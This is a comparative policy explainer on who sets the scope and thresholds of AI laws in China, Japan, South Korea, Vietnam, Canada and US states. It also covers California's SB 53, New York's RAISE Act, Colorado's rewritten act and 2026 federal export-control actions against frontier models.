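
China's legislature, the National People's Congress, plays almost no part in this rulemaking. The State Council, the country's cabinet, can change or annul a ministry's rules. Ministries normally have to publish draft rules for comment for 30 days, but they don't have to explain why they reject a comment. The State Council put comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda for 2026, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*, and in November the government's economic planning agency promised to speed it up. A general act could move some choices from ministries to the legislature, or it could just confirm the ministries' powers, as framework laws often do.

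### Japan's plan and guidelines

Japan's 2025 *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (official version, Japanese Law Translation, 2025) has 28 articles, ten of them about a strategic headquarters inside the government. It does not list risky uses or set a compute threshold. Article 18 provides for a national AI plan, which the cabinet adopted on 23 December 2025. Four days earlier, the government had approved guidelines on the proper development and use of AI.

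Japan's AI plan has already changed. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), in a translation dated 14 July 2026, refers to the December text as Japan's first plan and has a section on further revisions. The Diet, Japan's parliament, doesn't vote on these versions.

Companies face no fines under the act. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* explains that the government can give a company guidance and advice and publish its name. Publicity can hurt a company that depends on public contracts or consumer trust, so the guidelines may matter more than their legal status suggests. The act doesn't define serious misconduct, so the government has wide discretion over whom to name. But these measures are milder than a fine or a sales ban. Japanese companies also still have to follow privacy, copyright and product safety law.

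### The answers compared

The governments of South Korea and Vietnam have the most influence over whom their AI laws cover, although South Korea's government has so far used that influence mainly to keep companies outside the law's scope. The Canadian row describes the bill with the amendments the government proposed in 2023.

| Law | Who decides which systems it covers? | Who sets the numbers? | Can the legislature block the detailed rules? | Must the government consult outsiders? |
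|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | The Assembly listed ten areas. The government can add others by decree, and ministry guidelines largely decide individual cases | The government by decree, and the ministry by notice | No. It can ask the government to change a decree, or amend the Act | Yes, normally for 40 days on a decree and 20 on a notice |
| Canada, Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (died in 2025) | Parliament would have listed seven classes, and the cabinet could have added more. The original bill left the whole definition to the cabinet | The cabinet, by regulation | Rarely, and mostly on legal grounds | Normally, under cabinet policy |
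| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | The prime minister, by a list of 46 systems | The government by decree, apart from the transition periods in the law | Only if they conflict with a law | Yes, and the ministry consulted on the list |
| China, ministry measures | The ministries | Mostly a state standards committee | Not directly. The State Council can annul a ministry's rules | Yes, normally for 30 days |
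| Japan, AI promotion act | The Diet, but the act has no special category of risky systems | Nobody, because the act has no thresholds | No. The Diet can amend the act or question ministers | The act has no specific duty to consult on the plan |

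## How do US states and the federal government divide the work?

There is no agreed division. Congress has passed no general AI statute, so states have written their own laws, and federal officials rely on older powers over trade and national security. California and New York put the key definitions in their statutes, while Colorado leaves more to its attorney general. In June 2026 the federal government forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models, although it had no AI statute to apply.

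### How a US agency gets power to make rules

A federal agency can make binding rules only if Congress gives it that power in a statute. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 then sets the usual procedure, known as notice and comment:

1. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's gazette.
2. Anyone may comment, usually for 30 to 60 days.
3. The agency publishes the final rule with its reasons and has to answer the significant objections.
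4. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later, and people it harms can ask a court to annul it.

The chairs of the EU's code of practice had no duty like the one in the third step. But the American procedure isn't required for guidance or for rules on military and foreign affairs.

Congress can't veto a rule the way the European Parliament can veto a delegated act. The Supreme Court ended such vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so Congress now has to pass a law to undo a rule, and the president can veto that law.

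The courts set two further limits. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test much like the EU's ban on delegating essential elements. This limit is weak in practice, since the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only in 1935. The second limit comes from *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended a 40-year practice of judges accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they still respect a clear grant of discretion to the agency.

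If a US agency set a figure like the EU's 10^23 operations for a general-purpose model, a court's review would depend on what Congress had written. If the statute said only "significant generality", the court would choose the best reading itself and could ignore the agency's figure. If the statute told the agency to define the term, the court would mainly check that the agency had stayed within its power and reasoned sensibly.

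*Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies. State agencies act under state constitutions and state procedure laws, which differ.

### California keeps the numbers in the statute

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The law covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Both figures appear in the law's definitions, which AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces in *California SB 53* (2025).

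No agency can change the definitions. California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the state's Department of Technology to review them every year and recommend updates to the Legislature, which doesn't have to act on the advice. The first report is due on 1 January 2027.

The statute also lists what the department has to consider, including whether a developer can tell before training if the law will cover its model, and whether outsiders can check. Computation does well on the first criterion because developers plan it in advance, but badly on the second because many developers don't publish their figures.

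An earlier California bill, *SB 1047*, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, early drafts of the 2025 bill gave a similar power to the attorney general, but the final version did not give it to anyone.

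The statute still leaves a lot open, mostly for the companies to decide. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the risk and how it uses outside evaluators. The state sets no standard for any of this, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of the bill. If a company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which gives companies a reason to promise little. Signatories of the EU's code also set their own risk limits, but they must justify them to the AI Office.

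### New York adds an office that can make rules

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul objected in her memorandum to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The first version would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The final version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, takes most of its definitions from California and caps fines at $3 million. It applies from 1 January 2027.

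New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also uses the 10^26 and $500 million figures, but it creates an office with general rule-making power. The office may adopt rules to implement the act "as needed" and may consider further reporting or publication duties. It also sets the form that large developers must use to register, and those developers pay its running costs.

The office gives New York slightly more control over when developers report. Both laws require large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from using their own models internally, by default every three months. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the office has to agree to it.

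The office, DIGIT, is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Its first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, formerly head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened registration in November, and the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on the 17th (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

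New York's courts have their own test for whether an agency's rule exceeds its authority. In 1987 the state's highest court struck down a public health council's smoking ban because weighing health against business interests was a task for the legislature. It struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks in 2014 for similar reasons. DIGIT would have trouble defending a rule that told developers which safeguards to build. An added reporting duty would be easier to defend because the statute mentions that possibility.

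### Colorado rewrites its law before enforcing it

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the US law most similar to the EU's high-risk rules. It applied to "high-risk" systems used for important decisions about people, and it allowed but did not require the attorney general to write rules.

The law was due to apply from February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June (Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*). Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop the law. In April xAI and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked the federal court to pause enforcement, and the court agreed on the 27th, according to the National Law Review. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027.

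The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. Its main requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), are transparency, documentation and rights for affected people, who can sometimes ask for a human to reconsider a decision. The new law drops the duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which were at the centre of xAI's lawsuit. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many of the organisations likely to use such tools are exempt and that individuals can't sue.

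Colorado's legislature narrowed its AI law but gave the attorney general more to do. The attorney general must now finish making rules by 1 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). The law takes effect the same day, so companies may get the final rules as late as Korean companies got their decree.

The rules could matter more than the statute for the maker of the CV-sorting software. As in South Korea, much depends on how closely a person has to review the output before the software stops "materially influencing" the result, and the attorney general could settle that by rule.

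Coloradans elect their attorney general, so the usual complaint about unelected rule-makers is weaker there than in Brussels. Colorado's legislature also has a stronger check than the European Parliament, because new rules expire the following May unless the legislature extends them by law. However, it uses this power mainly to drop rules that go beyond an agency's powers.

### When 10^26 becomes the wrong number

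Suppose that by 2028, better algorithms let a company use 4 × 10^25 operations to train a model as capable as one that needed 10^26 when California passed SB 53. The model can give expert help with cyberattacks, but the California and New York laws don't cover it.

In California, the Department of Technology could recommend a lower threshold in its report of 1 January 2028. A legislator would then have to introduce a bill, both houses would have to pass it by the end of August, and the governor would have to sign it. An ordinary bill would take effect on 1 January 2029, a year after the recommendation. Opponents could lobby at each stage and then collect signatures for a referendum, which suspends a new law until voters decide. Tobacco companies used a referendum to delay California's ban on flavoured tobacco by about two years.

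New York's office will make its first recommendations in 2028. Changing the figure there also takes a bill and the governor's signature. New York has no referendum on ordinary laws, and a bill can take effect as soon as the governor signs it.

| | California | New York | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the threshold is | In the statute | In the statute | There is none, because coverage depends on how a tool is used |
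| Who recommends a change | Department of Technology, yearly from 2027 | DIGIT, yearly from 2028 | Not needed |
| Who can change the law's scope | Legislature and governor | Legislature and governor | Legislature and governor, with the attorney general filling in details by rule |
| What an agency can do alone | Nothing about the threshold | Possibly decide which computation counts | Clarify terms such as "materially influence" |
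| Who can object | Lobbyists and the public at hearings, the governor by veto, voters by referendum | Lobbyists and the public, the governor by veto | For rules, commenters, courts and the legislature |

DIGIT may be able to change which models exceed the compute threshold without changing the threshold itself. Both statutes count the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but they don't mention the computation a developer uses to generate training data with another model. If a company spent 8 × 10^25 operations on training and 3 × 10^25 on generating data, its total would exceed the threshold only if data generation counts. DIGIT could address this in a rule, after public comment, and a court could review it. SB 53 gives no California agency a similar power, so the attorney general would have to argue the point in a lawsuit.

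The threshold may also become too low, as the EU's has by some measures. That would do less harm in these states than in Europe, because a small company that passes 10^26 has only the lighter duties, such as publishing a transparency report and reporting incidents. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* still argues that the law's value depends on whether California keeps updating its definition.

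Colorado's law avoids the problem by having no compute threshold, but it covers only AI used to make consequential decisions about consumers. It therefore does not apply to a model that helps someone attack a power grid, however powerful the model is.

### How the states make room for Washington

California and New York both wrote their laws so that a federal system could take over part of the work. An agency in each state may designate federal rules on incident reporting as equivalent if they are roughly as strict or stricter. A developer can then follow the federal rules instead, though New York still requires copies of the reports. California's law, SB 53, also does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If Congress or a federal agency defines a frontier model, California's Department of Technology must align its recommendations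 with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and his order named Colorado's as an example of excessive regulation. Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, but an executive order can make the law more expensive to defend. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility". A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". That argument has some merit because a developer usually sells the same model in every state, but it applies less to California and New York, whose definitions are now nearly identical.

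### The federal framework of 2026

Federal policy on the most advanced models has come from the president and his departments. In 2023 President Biden's executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations and let the Commerce Department replace that threshold. President Trump removed the threshold by revoking the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

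On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order requires the national security agencies to build a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for the order's voluntary framework. Participating developers give the government access to the model up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

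| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on a voluntary framework |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department uses export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company withdraws them |
| Late June | OpenAI limits its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of US companies at the government's request |
| 1 July | Anthropic's models return |
| Early August | The administration reportedly completes the framework but doesn't publish it |
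| Early November | The administration is still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information |

The models were Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. A company that offers a chatbot to the public can hardly check every user's nationality, which probably explains why Americans lost access too.

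Export controls suit this kind of intervention. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department broad power over technology that could harm national security, and it exempts the department's decisions from notice and comment and from ordinary court review. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. The nondelegation doctrine offers little help, since the Supreme Court upheld a very broad power over arms exports in 1936 on the ground that it concerned foreign affairs.

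#### Is it a licensing system?

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the order created an involuntary system of pre-approval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes it as the worst kind of licensing, because the government intervened after the release and without clear criteria. It also suggests that the administration's earlier quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of Claude may have played a part, which would be hard to prove or disprove. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objects to how it did so.

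The administration responds that the framework is voluntary. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, and there is no public evidence of a penalty for developers that don't ask for a review. Officials acted against Fable 5 because of security fears, and a year-long rule-making would come too late for a model that people can already use to break into networks. There is also a reasonable case for secrecy, because a published test of hacking skills could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on it.

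The critics' best evidence is the incentive that developers face. After 12 June, any company about to release a powerful model knew that the government could take it off the market, so it was prudent to ask first. That works much like a licence, except that a licensing law would normally set criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The evidence is still thin, since it consists of one withdrawal and one known request within a few weeks, and the public can't see how often officials have approved or refused a model since. The argument for keeping the test secret also doesn't cover the procedure, because the government could keep the questions classified and still publish who decides, how long a decision takes and how a company can appeal.

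Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* sees the June order as typical of an administration that prefers broad discretion to ordinary rule-making. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" made case by case. A request such as the one to OpenAI leaves a court very little to review, because no rule exists and the company agreed. *Loper Bright* stops an agency from stretching a statute, but it doesn't restrain officials who make informal requests.

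### Detailed statutes and missing ones

Of the governments compared here, California gives its executive the least freedom, and its law is the most likely to go out of date. If the Legislature ignores the Department of Technology's advice, the 10^26 threshold for training computation will stay the same while training methods change, which is policy drift. Federal officials can update their test whenever they like, and it measures what a model can do, which is a better guide to danger than the computation used to train it. The federal method is therefore probably better at identifying dangerous models, although outsiders can't check whether officials apply it evenly.

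Even a broad delegation from Congress would restrict the federal government more than current law does. The European Commission can also order a model off the market, but EU law sets the conditions and the procedure. Congress has never set such conditions for AI models, so the Commerce Department could rely on a 2018 export statute that contains none.

A federal AI statute wouldn't automatically end this freedom, because the export law would remain in force unless Congress changed it. But the statute would give companies a better argument in court. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills, partly because Congress had considered giving the government that power and decided against it.

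Some state politicians now want their own executives to have emergency powers. On 23 November California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said his administration had drafted bills to let the state order the shutdown of an AI system that poses an imminent danger if its developer can't or won't contain it. He wants lawmakers to pass them within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, 2026, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The power would resemble the one that federal officials used in June, except that the Legislature would have voted on the conditions and a judge could check whether they were met. Thirty days is very little time to define "imminent danger", and if lawmakers leave the phrase undefined, the official who gives the order will decide what it means.
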